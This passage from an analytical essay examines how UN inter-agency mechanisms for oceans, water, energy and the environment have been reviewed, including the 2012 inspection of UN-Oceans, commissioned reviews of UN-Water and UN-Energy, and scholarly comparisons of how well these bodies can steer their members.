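The inspectors acknowledged that even a complete count of joint projects would be an imperfect measure of coordination. Two agencies might agree that one should work somewhere else. If the farming agency in the earlier example cancelled its wells because the aquifer could not support them, that would be successful coordination, but it would not add to the count. Two agencies might also run a joint project because a donor insisted, and duplicate a third agency's work. The survey had no figure from before UN-Oceans existed, so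 it cannot show whether joint work had become more common.

The more favorable statistics have similar weaknesses. According to the survey, 83% of activities matched the Millennium Development Goals and 55% matched the ocean goals agreed in Johannesburg. The unspecified shares were smaller, at 13% and 28%. But one of the Millennium Development Goals was to "ensure environmental sustainability", which almost any ocean project could be said to serve. Members could also have chosen all these projects without consulting anyone.

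### Five recommendations and an unpaid bill

Zahran and Inomata made five recommendations:

1. The General Assembly should recommend that each country name a national focal point for oceans, so that its delegates take consistent positions in different UN bodies.
2. The Secretary-General should ask UN-Oceans to revise its terms of reference, review them every three to four years and avoid overlaps with other mechanisms.
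3. The members' governing bodies should tell their agency heads to find the resources for a small dedicated secretariat by 2013.
4. The Secretary-General should have HLCP write working procedures by 2013, covering decisions, membership, meetings, task forces and reporting.
5. The General Assembly should ask the Secretary-General to make sure that UN-Oceans, UN-Water and UN-Energy set up regular coordination among themselves under HLCP.

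The last of these came about because the inspectors were disheartened to find that the three mechanisms had not coordinated with one another in any meaningful way in almost a decade. Their leaders met once a year, but the inspectors heard of real coordination only between UN-Water and UN-Energy.

The inspectors' most concrete proposal was a secretariat with two or three professionals and one support post, enough to survey members' activities, run a website and help agencies design joint projects. They wanted to house it somewhere neutral, because a host agency might push its own agenda. But their fallback option carried the same risk, since it relied on a single official, probably on loan from whichever organisation held the chair for that two-year term.

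The inspectors did not estimate the cost of the three or four posts. At the rates UN-Water budgeted for its core staff in 2024 and 2025, they would cost roughly $600,000 to $850,000 a year, or around $50,000 per member if split evenly among 14 members. This is only a rough guide, since prices were lower in 2012 and support staff cost less than professionals. It suggests the sum was small for the large agencies, though perhaps not for a member with only a marginal interest in the sea.

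The inspectors suggested that members share the cost or lend staff. They had little hope of money from governments, because the states they consulted said they were unwilling to fund a secretariat for an internal mechanism of the agencies. The inspectors replied that even an internal mechanism needs some money, if only to get people to its meetings. Many interviewees, especially from governments, seemed to think that coordination cost nothing. Many of the states that were unwilling to pay also complained that they knew too little about UN-Oceans, and a few admitted that they had never heard of it before 2010.

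The inspectors also wanted an agency head to lead UN-Oceans, as one already did at UN-Water and UN-Energy. They considered leadership one of the most important reasons those two had done better. But their own comparison gives some reason to doubt this, because it includes UN-Energy's admission that fewer than half of its 21 members contributed regularly, even with an agency head in charge.

### The agencies' reply

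The agency heads replied through the CEB in November 2012 with *Evaluation of UN-Oceans* (United Nations, 2012). They welcomed the inspection, generally supported its conclusions and agreed that a small dedicated team was "indispensable". They also repeated the figures of 83% and 55% for projects that matched international goals. They mentioned that the inspectors had looked for the share of projects that were joint, but did not give the result.

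The reservations came from "some organizations", which the reply did not name. They wanted a light, flexible and cheap mechanism and feared that the inspectors' proposals would make it costlier and more rigid. They complained that the inspectors had given too little information about annual costs, and they could not easily see how the expense would help them carry out their own mandates. Some might have to reconsider whether taking part in UN-Oceans was still worthwhile. This reads as a polite warning that they could leave, which a voluntary mechanism can do little to prevent.

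DESA had offered to act as the secretariat, as it did for UN-Water and UN-Energy. When members discussed the offer in Yeosu, DESA said it could help in the short to medium term but would need more resources after that. Members agreed to treat the offer as temporary until the inspection was final and the General Assembly had decided. They also discussed a trust fund but did not agree on one, and some wanted to define the purpose of UN-Oceans before deciding how to pay for its staff.

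They were also divided on leadership. According to UN-Oceans, the law of the sea division wondered whether putting an agency head in charge would make the mechanism less flexible, while others replied that UN-Oceans needed a champion among the agency heads. They did agree that UN-Oceans should work within its members' existing mandates and create none of its own. As a caution, DESA recalled that when UN-Water had tried to carry out projects in individual countries, some governments and UN agencies had informally asked for the projects to stop.

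The CEB was less supportive of the fifth recommendation, on formal coordination among the three mechanisms. It only took note of the idea, and pointed out that HLCP had created all three and was still actively involved.

FAO published its own comments alongside the report. In FAO's *Evaluation of UN-Oceans* (2013), the director-general supported stronger and more visible leadership. FAO's direct contribution to the proposed secretariat would be to continue the useful work it was already doing as secretariat for the UN Atlas of the Oceans.

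### What happened to the recommendations

The second recommendation had the clearest result. UN-Oceans drafted new terms of reference, and HLCP supported them in October 2012. The General Assembly then spent another year on the subject, and in December 2013 it approved terms that member states, rather than the agencies, had prepared, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Update on IOC Contribution to United Nations Initiatives (2014)* (2014).

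Governments had reasons to want control over UN-Oceans. At a meeting on ocean affairs in mid-2012, some had asked to take part in its meetings and decisions. Its members all opposed letting states join, because they thought this would turn it into a political forum. The Oceans Compact added to the friction. At a briefing by Achim Steiner, who then headed UNEP and chaired HLCP, several countries complained of too little consultation on the Compact's action plan, IISD reported. Steiner promised more consultation but maintained that the Compact was the Secretary-General's responsibility, not something for governments to negotiate.

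UN-Oceans did not get a secretariat in the form the inspectors proposed. DESA's offer lapsed, and the law of the sea division, as focal point, now convenes the meetings, maintains the website and represents UN-Oceans before the CEB and HLCP. The division provides the fairly neutral home the inspectors wanted, but no team works only on UN-Oceans.

The Assembly made some of the changes to working procedures that the inspectors had wanted from HLCP. UN-Oceans must now meet at least once a year, preferably at UN headquarters and if possible during the governments' annual consultations on the oceans, so members still have to fit their meetings around another event. It must also send the Assembly a yearly report on its activities, which gives governments the reporting they had asked for.

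The new terms went against the inspectors' advice on leadership. The agencies' 2012 draft would have allowed an agency head to serve as chair. Under the terms that governments approved, participants elect one of those present to chair each meeting. The UN Legal Counsel gives UN-Oceans a senior official in a central role, but no chair has two years to win over the other agency heads.

Two recommendations had little visible effect. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's 2014 summary of the new terms of reference included neither national focal points nor any formal link with UN-Water and UN-Energy. Setting up focal points was bound to be difficult because it depended on ministries in nearly 200 countries. A formal link should have been easier, since it involved only the three mechanisms and the committee that had founded them.

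UN-Oceans grew to include 22 UN entities and the International Seabed Authority after the law of the sea division sent out invitations in December 2013. At their first meeting under the new terms, in February 2014, the members agreed to build an online calendar of ocean meetings and an inventory of their mandates and priorities, which would help them find areas for possible cooperation. The inventory was a more modest project than the inspectors' survey, because a list of mandates shows only what each agency is allowed to do. Two agencies would have to compare their actual plans to discover a clash over the same stretch of coast.

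## What commissioned reviews found at UN-Water and UN-Energy

The fullest accounts of how UN-Water and UN-Energy worked come from three reviews, dated 2009, 2010 and 2018, that the mechanisms or their chairs commissioned. The people under review therefore helped decide what the reviewers asked and whom they asked, whereas the Joint Inspection Unit chose its own questions when it examined UN-Oceans. Many of the three reviews' findings are still unflattering, and these are easier to believe than the praise.

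### Who ordered the reviews and who answered

UN-Water's programme managers decided in early 2009 to seek an outside review. The chair and secretary compared three bids, consulted the members and hired International Organisation Development (IOD), a British consultancy. Keen and Ratynska (2009), in *External Review of UN-Water*, called their work a relatively "light touch" assessment, based mostly on documents and on what people thought of UN-Water. They wanted their report to reflect the views of members, partners and donors, a more modest aim than checking whether those views were right.

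The reviewers reported 45 interviews and sent out 75 questionnaires, of which 21 came back. *UN-Water External Review*, UN-Water's formal reply by Steduto, Adeel and colleagues, gives a total of only 45 people, including officials from 15 of the 26 members, so some people seem to have both given an interview and returned a questionnaire.

Kandeh Yumkella, then chair of UN-Energy, ordered its 2010 review. Two officials from his own agency, the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), led the work, with help from Keen and another IOD consultant. According to UN-Energy (2010), the team held 20 interviews and received 13 completed questionnaires. It started from the premise that an effective UN-Energy would improve the UN's work and that carrying on as before was not viable, which left little room to conclude that UN-Energy should close or stay as it was.

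For the next review, *External Review of UN-Water*, Swann and André (2018) sent 62 interview requests and spoke to 43 people, including the sitting chair, two former chairs and four of UN-Water's core staff. Two more people answered in writing. The reviewers also asked 30 other contacts at members and partners to fill in an online survey. They received two replies after two requests, and two more after a third request sent four days before Christmas. All four replies came from partners, so no UN agency answered the survey.

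| Review | Ordered by | Carried out by | Interviews | Questionnaires returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-Water, 2009 | Its programme managers | Consultants | 45 | 21 of 75 |
| UN-Energy, 2010 | Its chair | Staff of the chair's agency, with consultants | 20 | 13 |
| UN-Water, 2018 | UN-Water | Consultants | 43, plus 2 written answers | 4 of 30 |

### Better meetings, little effect in countries

In 2009 nearly everyone Keen and Ratynska heard from agreed that UN-Water had improved communication among its members and that the UN needed something like it. The UN members did not want a new water agency. People praised the recent chairs, whose job one person compared to herding cats. Keen and Ratynska also heard that UN-Water performed despite its structures, because so much depended on a few individuals.

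UN-Water did worse further from headquarters. Keen and Ratynska called the regional level a "major gap", and the strongest outside criticism was of UN-Water's work in individual countries. Every donor they spoke to had expected it to influence the UN's planning in countries much more than it did. Most people also felt it was not yet adding significant value to the UN's existing programmes and projects. One questionnaire respondent described UN-Water as too much of an "add on", when members should have been using it to coordinate work they already had under way.

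The questionnaire is a poor guide to any of this. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, and the statements that UN-Water had enhanced the UN's impact at the regional and global levels both averaged 3.00. But on the regional statement, six people gave the lowest mark and seven gave the highest. The average doesn't show that split, so the reviewers were probably right to put more weight on the interviews.

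The 2018 scores fall more steeply from the global level down. On a scale where 5 meant highly effective, Swann and André reported an average of 3.2 for coordination in the international water community, 2.0 at regional level and 1.6 in individual countries. Only 18 people scored the regional level and 19 the country level. Some said country work wasn't UN-Water's job, so the low scores partly reflect its mandate. They still matter, because overlap mostly happens in countries. In the wells example, the two agencies would be competing for the same aquifer in one dry district, where UN-Water has little presence.

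Swann and André traced much of the problem to the members' separate boards and priorities, which left UN-Water dependent on the good judgement and goodwill of the programme managers. One interviewee said that all the agencies favoured coordinating the others, but "none of them wish to be coordinated themselves". The reviewers noticed that managers at meetings would tell UN-Water "you need to do this", as if they weren't UN-Water themselves. Some missed deadlines for papers or arrived unprepared.

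Some interviewees wanted more senior officials at the meetings, because a programme manager often cannot agree to drop an activity that another agency does better. Others thought that senior officials would make the discussions more bureaucratic and less informed. Both views seem right, since senior officials could agree to drop activities but know less about the programmes.

The biggest change at UN-Water since 2009 was having an agency head as chair. Swann and André called this a "game changer" for UN-Water's visibility and its power to bring people together. But the chair had little time for UN-Water, and the vice-chair had to cover many of the meetings. By then UN-Water also had a larger staff and had closed two programmes that distracted it, so the reviewers could not separate the chair's effect from that of the other changes.

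### What UN-Water did with the advice

Keen and Ratynska wanted a permanent team of four to six people that would support each chair and remain when the chair changed. UN-Water put this off. Steduto and colleagues cited its finances and kept its two existing technical advisers, adding only a communications post. They also liked that staff were already spread over several places, because this signalled that UN-Water was not a new organisation. The larger team came later, and by 2018 Swann and André counted seven staff.

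The change recommended for the trust fund came sooner, but little of it was due to the review. FAO had administered the fund since 2007, and Keen and Ratynska recommended a neutral manager such as UNOPS. But the members had already agreed on a permanent, independent administrator at the meeting where they ordered the review, and they chose UNOPS in August 2009, a month before the final report. UN-Water also created a Joint Steering Group, made up of the chair, vice-chair, secretary and four elected members, to decide on budget allocations between meetings.

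Keen and Ratynska had also heard doubts about UN-Water's programmes, which had their own offices and funding. Some people thought the programmes served their host agencies more than UN-Water. One programme, in Bonn, worked on training with German money, and another, in Zaragoza, worked on publicity with Spanish support. UN-Water discontinued both after an assessment in December 2014.

Keen and Ratynska proposed pilots to test coordination within countries, but this recommendation, the one that mattered most to donors, made no progress for years. UN-Water produced 13 country briefs and a study of coordination at country level, but nine years later Swann and André found that it still had no mechanism for coordinating within countries. A regional arrangement in Africa had also ended after a critical review. Money was part of the difficulty, as was the resistance to UN-Water's country projects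 that DESA recalled.

Swann and André made ten recommendations. UN-Water's *Management Response External Review 2018* (2019) lists what followed:

- UN-Water revised its terms of reference and those of its management bodies.
- It put off the idea of a UN special representative for water, preferring for the moment to seek visibility in other ways.
- It kept most partners out of the closed sessions where members take decisions, but gave them more time to speak elsewhere.
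- It promised better financial reporting, a study of its publicity work and a strategy for its role in countries.
- It drew up an inventory of which organisation worked on which water goal.

The inventory covered only part of what the reviewers had asked for, which was a regularly updated map of members' priorities and main activities that pointed out duplication. UN-Water recorded each organisation's main involvement under each goal or target, and hoped that the inventory would become a tool for coordination. A list by target would look the same whether two agencies working on that target duplicated nothing or overlapped badly in one district.

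Financial reporting has been a problem for much longer. Donors complained in 2009 that they couldn't see how UN-Water spent their money. In 2018 members felt that the steering group lacked clear figures on which to base its decisions. A later outside review of UN-Water's monitoring work again asked for accounts detailed and timely enough to manage with. Staff replied in UN-Water's *External Mid-term Review of IMI-SDG6 Phase 2 Management Response* (2022) that the agencies' policies ruled out reporting in any other format or on any other timetable. UN-Water therefore relied on informal and sometimes incomplete figures. Members that can't align their accounts for a joint project would presumably find it even harder to align their separate programmes.

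### UN-Energy's inactive members

The reviewers had much less to examine at UN-Energy, which had no full-time staff in 2010. UNIDO paid for most of its modest programme because UNIDO's head chaired UN-Energy. The secretariat mainly organised meetings and video conferences. Membership was informal, which may help explain why fewer than half of the 21 members contributed regularly. The reviewers described UN-Energy as a central body with limited formal power over a varied group of organisations.

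They also explained why it stayed that way. A central office in such a network needs money and staff to show members some early benefit, but members are reluctant to provide either, or to accept its guidance, until they have seen that benefit. UN-Energy's terms of reference made matters worse because they left its role and the criteria for success unclear.

Members had cooperated on some work. They had reached a common UN position on biofuels, published joint papers and worked together on energy modelling in Ghana and China. The reviewers' best example of large-scale joint programming was a programme in West Africa with the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, which aimed to attract private investment in renewable energy. It came with outside funding, which may be why agencies found it worth joining.

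The reviewers offered three possible futures and declined to recommend any of them:

| Option | Staff | Annual budget | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge network | 3–5 | $2–3 million | A dedicated secretariat and a small fund for joint activities |
| Advisory coalition | 6–8 | $5–7 million | A board of about ten prominent people and common indicators |
| Global platform | Over 20 | $15–20 million | An assembly including governments; members give up some control in a few areas |

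Only the last option would have brought UN-Energy close to steering its members' work, because members would have had to let it lead a single workplan in those areas. That option would also have needed a resolution from governments. The cheaper options would have provided better information and some money for joint work, but each member could still have ignored the others.

None of the three seems to have happened in full. Swann and André found in 2018 that UN-Energy had 18 members and that its secretariat was still at DESA. Its public description shows no core budget. Yumkella's drive may have hidden UN-Energy's weakness for a while. The reviewers praised him but warned that he would be hard to replace and that people might come to see UN-Energy as one man's project.

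### Did UN-Water secure the water goal?

Swann and André reported that the people they consulted gave UN-Water much of the credit for Goal 6, the water goal among the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that governments adopted in 2015. They called UN-Water's work on the new development agenda its "star contribution".

UN-Water had a plausible way to influence the outcome. Its members could agree on technical advice, its chair could raise water with other agency heads, and government negotiators could get one UN view instead of two dozen. In the 2018 review, respondents rated its technical input to the new agenda at nearly 4 out of 5, but its input to the Paris climate agreement, adopted the same year as the agenda, at less than 2. The reviewers noted that UN-Water had played no active part in the climate conferences. The difference in ratings suggests that respondents weren't simply praising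 everything UN-Water did.

But the evidence comes almost entirely from people in or near UN-Water. Governments negotiated the goals, and the reviewers cited no draft that changed after UN-Water gave its advice. They acknowledged in an annex that, although water had gained importance, UN-Water's contribution to this was "difficult to say".

Governments had also set targets for drinking water and sanitation before UN-Water existed, so the new goals were likely to include them. Energy got its own goal, Goal 7, although UN-Energy had no full-time staff in 2010 and many of its members were inactive. The oceans got Goal 14, although UN-Oceans had no budget and inspectors had recently found it struggling to hold meetings. Because all three subjects got a goal, Goal 6 on water is weak evidence for the value of having the strongest of the three mechanisms.

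The comparison has its own weakness, because energy did not rely on UN-Energy alone. The Secretary-General had also launched Sustainable Energy for All, a campaign for energy access, efficiency and renewables. Perhaps water would have needed a similar campaign if UN-Water had not existed.

I think governments would probably have adopted a goal on water without UN-Water, but perhaps a narrower one. Goal 6 goes well beyond drinking water and sanitation to cover pollution, water use, management and ecosystems, and many agencies had something to contribute on these subjects. Comparing successive drafts of the goal, or interviewing the negotiators, could show whether UN-Water's advice made the difference.

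UN-Water made a similar claim about a 2018 General Assembly resolution that called for a UN water conference in 2023. It said that its technical advice helped guide the negotiations and that many elements of the advice ended up in the text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–3 April 2025* (2025) recounts that the conference took place and was the first of its kind since 1977. The resolution's text would be a better test of UN-Water's influence than water's general rise in prominence, because anyone can compare the text with the advice, but a match would not rule out that governments already had the same ideas.

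### Who would have monitored the goal anyway?

The case for UN-Water's role in monitoring is stronger, because it is easier to see what existed before. WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, set up their Joint Monitoring Programme for drinking water and sanitation in 1990, 13 years before UN-Water began. FAO had its own database on water use. In 2009, one respondent thought that UN-Water had added only marginally to this work. The statement that UN-Water had provided coherent monitoring received an average score of 2.52, the lowest in the questionnaire's first section.

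UN-Water's work grew after 2015. The existing monitoring programmes covered drinking water, sanitation and some of the conditions for providing them, but Goal 6 also had targets for pollution, efficiency, management and ecosystems. With UN-Water's direct support, the agencies set up an initiative to monitor these too and bring all the results together. Each agency still collects the data for its own indicators, while UN-Water coordinates the initiative and provides access to the results in one place.

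Without UN-Water, the world would probably still have had figures on drinking water and toilets. Agencies might also have monitored the other targets separately, since governments wanted indicators for all of them. UN-Water most likely added a shared data portal, common reports and a network of contacts in governments. These have lasted, and the United Nations published a joint report on the goal, *Ten Years of SDG 6 and the Path to 2030+*, in July 2026.

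The consultancy PEMConsult reviewed the monitoring initiative for the period from January 2019 to February 2022, and UN-Water's staff replied on behalf of its steering committee. The staff welcomed the finding that the initiative was relevant and showed positive signs in its support to countries. They admitted that use of the data within countries, especially across all the indicators together, "has not been achieved". They considered the initiative accountable only for its outputs, such as databases, reports and training, because governments decide what to do with them.

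That division of responsibility is fair, but it demands little of the initiative. A government could faithfully report a polluted river every year and do nothing about it, and the initiative would still meet its obligations. PEMConsult wanted the initiative to concentrate on 25 to 30 countries where it could work closely with officials over several years. UN-Water agreed only in part, because different indicators might require different countries and the work might need more money.

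Technopolis Group's *Evaluation of UNESCO's World Water Assessment Programme* (2024), conducted from November 2023 to April 2024, found that the *World Water Development Report*, which the programme prepares, was cited five times as often in 2023 as in 2015. Awareness of the report was weaker in Africa. More citations mean that more people use the report, but an agency can contribute a chapter without changing any of its projects.

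### The trouble with asking the members

Reviews that rely on participants tend to get responses from people who still care, since officials who have given up on a mechanism are unlikely to answer repeated emails about it. Of the 49 people who contributed to the 2018 review, 36 scored UN-Water's international coordination, giving it an average of 3.2. If the other 13, and the 26 people who never answered the survey, had all given it a 2, the average would have been about 2.6. Nobody knows what they would have answered, and some scores may be missing only because an interviewer skipped the question, but including these people could have changed the average substantially.

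Those who do answer often have a stake in the mechanism. Programme managers have put time into it and may need to justify it to their own agencies. Partners would like more access, which the 2018 reviewers recommended considering. Secretariat staff depend on it for their jobs. One respondent to the 2009 survey objected to being asked about UN-Water's global impact because members "have a biased opinion".

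Another problem is that the client who pays for a review also writes its terms of reference, and consultants who want more work have a reason to keep that client happy. UN-Water asked its 2009 reviewers how to enhance and sustain the mechanism, but its specific questions did not include whether the mechanism should exist. IOD worked on the UN-Energy review the following year. Nothing suggests that its consultants bent their findings to get that job, but consultants in that position have an incentive to do so.

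For their 2009 review, Keen and Ratynska rated UN-Water with traffic-light colours and presented a draft to its members in Stockholm before finishing it. They then changed three ratings. Governance improved, losing a partly red rating, but communication and task forces both got slightly worse. These changes suggest that if members pressed for a kinder report, they had little success.

Consultants also tend to recommend more of whatever they are reviewing. All three reviews favoured, or at least offered as an option, more staff, money or standing. But the Joint Inspection Unit did the same for UN-Oceans, and no mechanism had hired it. The members may have needed the help. Both the inspectors and the consultants also spent most of their time with officials who believed in coordination and wanted the means to do it.

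The larger gap is in the evidence the reviewers collected. Keen and Ratynska acknowledged that UN-Water had started without targets or a baseline, which made its effects hard to measure. None of the three teams compared members' programmes before and after they joined, and their findings include no case of an agency dropping or merging a programme because of UN-Water or UN-Energy. By contrast, the inspectors who reviewed UN-Oceans asked members for a list of projects, though the members filled it in poorly.

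The 2018 review appears to be the latest of UN-Water as a whole. Later evaluations have covered parts of its work or the wider field. UNEG, the network of UN evaluation offices, lists a joint synthesis of evaluations of the UN system's work on Goal 6. It aimed to draw lessons across agencies and identify gaps in the evidence, not to assess what UN-Water itself had changed.

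## What scholars found by comparing the mechanisms

There is little academic work on the mechanisms, but it avoids one weakness of the commissioned reviews because the mechanisms did not hire the scholars who wrote it. Schubert and Gupta wrote in 2013 that scientific publications on such bodies hardly existed, and their paper still appears to be the most direct comparison. It covers UN-Water, UN-Energy and the UN Environment Management Group (EMG), but not UN-Oceans.

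The scholars mainly studied UN-Water. They added UN-Energy and UN-Oceans because energy and the environment are relevant to water, and because both mechanisms had been running for some years. They used the mechanisms' own documents, evaluations where these existed, and confidential interviews with experts that Schubert had conducted for a master's thesis in 2010. Confidentiality probably made the experts franker, but because of it readers can't tell which agencies the critics worked for.

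Schubert and Gupta's paper was also already a little out of date when it appeared, because its interviews were old. It describes a UN-Water whose members elected the chair by rotation, but an agency head took over as chair in 2012, the change that most impressed the 2018 reviewers.

### The Environment Management Group

Unlike the other mechanisms, the EMG has a parent organisation, UNEP. The head of UNEP chairs the EMG, and UNEP provides its secretariat in Geneva. The General Assembly decided in 1999 to create the EMG to improve coordination on the environment and human settlements, and it first met in January 2001. Senior officials from the member organisations choose the issues and hand each one to a temporary group, which UNEP normally leads. The EMG had 46 members in 2012, including the secretariats of environmental treaties. The UN Environment Management Group's *About EMG* puts the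 number at 51.

By 2012 these groups had worked on biodiversity, land and the "green economy". The EMG also dealt with the UN's own purchasing and carbon emissions. The biodiversity group wrote a report for a special session of the General Assembly in 2010 and for the biodiversity treaty's conference that October, to help governments set their next targets. An earlier group had tried to harmonise the reports that countries must file under several biodiversity treaties. The result was modest for a problem that seems well suited to coordination: the effort led to bilateral meetings between UNEP and the treaty secretariats.

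### How the three mechanisms scored

Schubert and Gupta rated each mechanism on 17 criteria, with a plus, a plus/minus or a minus. Eight criteria concern tasks, such as keeping an overview of existing work, sharing knowledge, promoting joint programmes and agreeing on a position for the whole UN system. Four concern organisation and money: staff, core funding, contact with non-governmental organisations, and how firmly the mechanism is anchored in another institution. The last five concern the mechanism's capacity to steer: its mandate, authority, resources, and links to policy processes and to other actors.

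Adding up their ratings gives this picture:

| Criteria | EMG | UN-Energy | UN-Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (8) | 3 plus, 2 mixed, 3 minus | 2 plus, 3 mixed, 3 minus | 3 plus, 5 mixed |
| Organisation and money (4) | 1 mixed, 3 minus | 4 minus | 1 plus, 3 minus |
| Capacity to steer (5) | 1 mixed, 4 minus | 5 minus | 2 mixed, 3 minus |

Of the mechanisms' 15 ratings for aspects of steering, 12 are minuses, three are mixed and none is a plus. UN-Water received two of the mixed ratings, for its mandate and its links to other actors. The EMG received the third for its links to policy processes, which it owes to UNEP.

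The individual ratings are less reliable than the overall pattern. Schubert and Gupta don't explain the difference between a plus and a plus/minus, and they rate partly what a mechanism is mandated to do and partly what it does in practice. UN-Energy has a plus for coherent support to countries, although fewer than half of its members contributed regularly at the time. UN-Water and UN-Energy both have a minus for core funding, although UN-Water had a trust fund of about $2 million a year and UN-Energy had nothing similar.

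### Three features that might help

Schubert and Gupta propose three features that may make a mechanism better at coordinating.

One advantage of the EMG is its link to UNEP, which has a clear mandate for the environment. The EMG can draw on UNEP's staff and standing and follow up its decisions. No organisation has a comparable position on water or energy. Schubert and Gupta also see a drawback, because a mechanism so close to one organisation tends to adapt to the needs of a few members. If FAO had housed UN-Water permanently, for example, WHO might reasonably have worried that irrigation would come before drinking water.

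They also want a mechanism's outputs to feed into formal decisions. UN-Water and UN-Energy published briefs and presented common positions at conferences, but nobody had formally asked for these and no official process had to consider them. Schubert and Gupta compare these outputs to "free-floating advice". The EMG's biodiversity report, by contrast, had a deadline and an audience that was about to make a decision.

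The last feature is formal ties with organisations outside the UN. UN-Water gave these organisations permanent partner status and included them in its task forces, while UN-Energy and the EMG cooperated with them case by case. Schubert and Gupta claim only that such ties may extend a mechanism's outreach. A partner such as WaterAid can bring expertise and publicity, but it has no more power than UN-Water to make two agencies adjust their programmes.

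Schubert and Gupta rightly call all this "hypotheses that need further testing". Three cases are too few to separate the possible explanations. The EMG is their only example of the first two features, so any advantage it has could come from its link to UNEP, its link to formal decisions, or having a chair whose own organisation cares about the subject. UN-Water is their only example of formal partnership.

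The study also didn't measure outcomes. Schubert and Gupta consider the EMG "relatively more effective" because of its link to UNEP, but they did not count overlapping programmes before and after the EMG began, or compare them with overlaps in water and energy. Their own ratings don't clearly support the claim either. UN-Water, which lacked the first two features, has four pluses and six minuses, while the EMG has three pluses and ten minuses. Someone who gives more weight to links to formal decisions could still prefer the EMG, but they would be assuming the importance of the feature being tested.

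Schubert and Gupta expected the UN Environment Management Group (EMG) to grow stronger because governments had decided at Rio+20 to strengthen UNEP's coordinating role. The EMG's *SWFS Update 2025* (2025) provides a rough check on that prediction. In it, the EMG reported progress but acknowledged that full coherence across the UN system remained a challenge. It asked for stronger incentives to collaborate, more capacity for joint work and sustainable financing, which are close to the deficiencies Schubert and Gupta recorded twelve years earlier. Because it faces the UN80 review, the EMG has some reason to emphasise what it could do with more support, but no obvious reason to understate its success.

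In the UN80 debate, Stakeholder Forum's *IOMC A case study for EMG Reform Under the UN80 Process* (2026) traces the EMG's authority to a top-down decision by governments, which neither UN-Water nor UN-Energy had. If a General Assembly decision were enough to make agencies cooperate, the EMG should by now be much better at getting them to do so than UN-Water or UN-Energy.

The 2024 water strategy tests the idea about formal decisions. UN-Water developed it, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, and this time governments had formally requested the advice. But UN-Water's members still decide which of their own projects to submit. UN-Oceans has had a permanent home in the law of the sea division and a duty to report to the Assembly since 2013, and it cannot make its members change a project either. So the first two features may help a mechanism be heard without giving it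 much influence over its members.

### Cheap to create, unable to steer

The main contribution of the paper is an argument about why weak mechanisms are so common. It goes roughly like this:

1. Governments can reorganise a field in many ways, from founding a new agency with authority over others to setting up a loose network. The network is the easiest to agree on, because it threatens nobody's mandate, costs little and avoids long legal disputes.
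2. A network is enough where the members' programmes already fit together. The members only need to learn about each other's work and connect it.
3. But a field needs coordination because mandates, policies and programmes diverge or compete. Removing an overlap means that somebody has to change course, so coordination comes to involve some steering.
4. Diplomatic persuasion can sometimes achieve this, but it often takes authority and resources.
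5. The mechanisms have little of either, since a body with real authority would have upset the existing balance of power and would have been much harder to create. The low political and financial cost that got them started therefore also leaves them little ability to steer.

In the wells example, a network could help arrange the shared survey but could not get the farming agency to drop its project. Schubert and Gupta call the mandate of these mechanisms contradictory because they are supposed to make the system more coherent while leaving every member's power intact.

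They add that coordinating unwilling members is so difficult that mechanisms sometimes run their own projects, which further confuses their role. UN-Water's former programmes in Bonn and Zaragoza fit this description.

The commissioned reviews support the first four steps fairly well, but the fifth is less secure. All three mechanisms had low costs and little authority, and the study includes no expensive or powerful body for comparison, so it cannot show that a costlier mechanism would have steered any better. Even with ten times the money, UN-Water might still have been unable to stop an agency from drilling. Schubert and Gupta write only that low cost "may" imply a low ability to steer.

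Scholars who compared the mechanisms credit them with helping to set agendas, sharing knowledge, providing a forum for discussion and bringing experts together. The people they interviewed thought that small networks adapted quickly and had little bureaucracy, though it was often unclear who was accountable, because responsibility moved among rotating chairs and task force leaders.

How disappointing this record seems depends on what the problem requires. Schubert and Gupta believe sustainable development requires restructuring how the world produces, trades and consumes, and a network that makes marginal improvements falls far short of that. Dellapenna, Gupta and colleagues (2013), in *Thinking about the future of global water governance*, likewise expected water problems to become too severe for existing approaches. A reader who only wanted fewer duplicate surveys and common statistics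 could accept the same evidence and be fairly satisfied with UN-Water.

### UN-Water as a bridge between experts and politics

Schubert and Gupta cite Baumgartner's 2010 thesis on UN-Water for their point about free-floating advice. A journal article of the same name, *UN-Water and its Role in Global Water Governance*, instead examines UN-Water's influence on how people discuss water, especially in relation to climate change and integrated water resources management, the idea that officials should plan all uses of a river basin together. It draws on official documents, an external review and interviews with experts.

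The article describes UN-Water as a bridge between the experts in the background of water policy and the politicians in the foreground. This role is more useful than "information exchange" sounds. A hydrologist at UNESCO and a health specialist at WHO may each know something that negotiators need, and UN-Water can turn it into one short text that the whole UN system supports. But such a text influences what governments discuss and doesn't necessarily change what the agencies do.

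### An ocean mechanism without staff

In *Governance*, a chapter of an assessment of the open ocean, Mahon, Fanning and colleagues (2016) examined 100 international agreements that apply to waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. They found that the agreements on fisheries, pollution and biodiversity formed separate networks. UN-Oceans is responsible for linking these networks at the global level but has "no staff or resources to do the job".

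This finding agrees with what the inspectors found in 2012, and it came after the new terms of reference. It is slightly too strong if taken literally, because officials in the law of the sea division support UN-Oceans alongside their other duties. UNEP and UNESCO's oceanographic commission published the assessment, and both are members of UN-Oceans that could have paid for staff themselves.

Judging by the rest of the chapter, more staff might not help UN-Oceans achieve much, because it would still be connecting many bodies that have little power themselves. Mahon and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 3 at seven stages, from scientific advice to decisions, implementation and review. Most agreements scored 3 on advice, because they clearly set out who provides it. Most scored only 1 on decisions, because the decisions were recommendations that countries could ignore. In the agreements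 meant to put broader treaties into practice, the most common score for implementation was 0, meaning it was left entirely to each country.

The scores are based on written rules, and Mahon and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They did not assess whether any of these arrangements was effective. They explain why UN-Oceans might struggle to link the agreements, but they did not examine its work in detail.

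UN-Oceans still meets and organises events. According to its *An inter-agency mechanism on ocean and coastal issues within the UN system*, it held side events at the UN ocean conference in Nice in June 2025 and at the climate conference in Belém that November. In January 2026 it brought agency heads together to discuss coordinating capacity-building. The inspectors had complained that agency heads gave UN-Oceans low priority, so this one meeting is some improvement.

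### Why governments kept energy away from the UN

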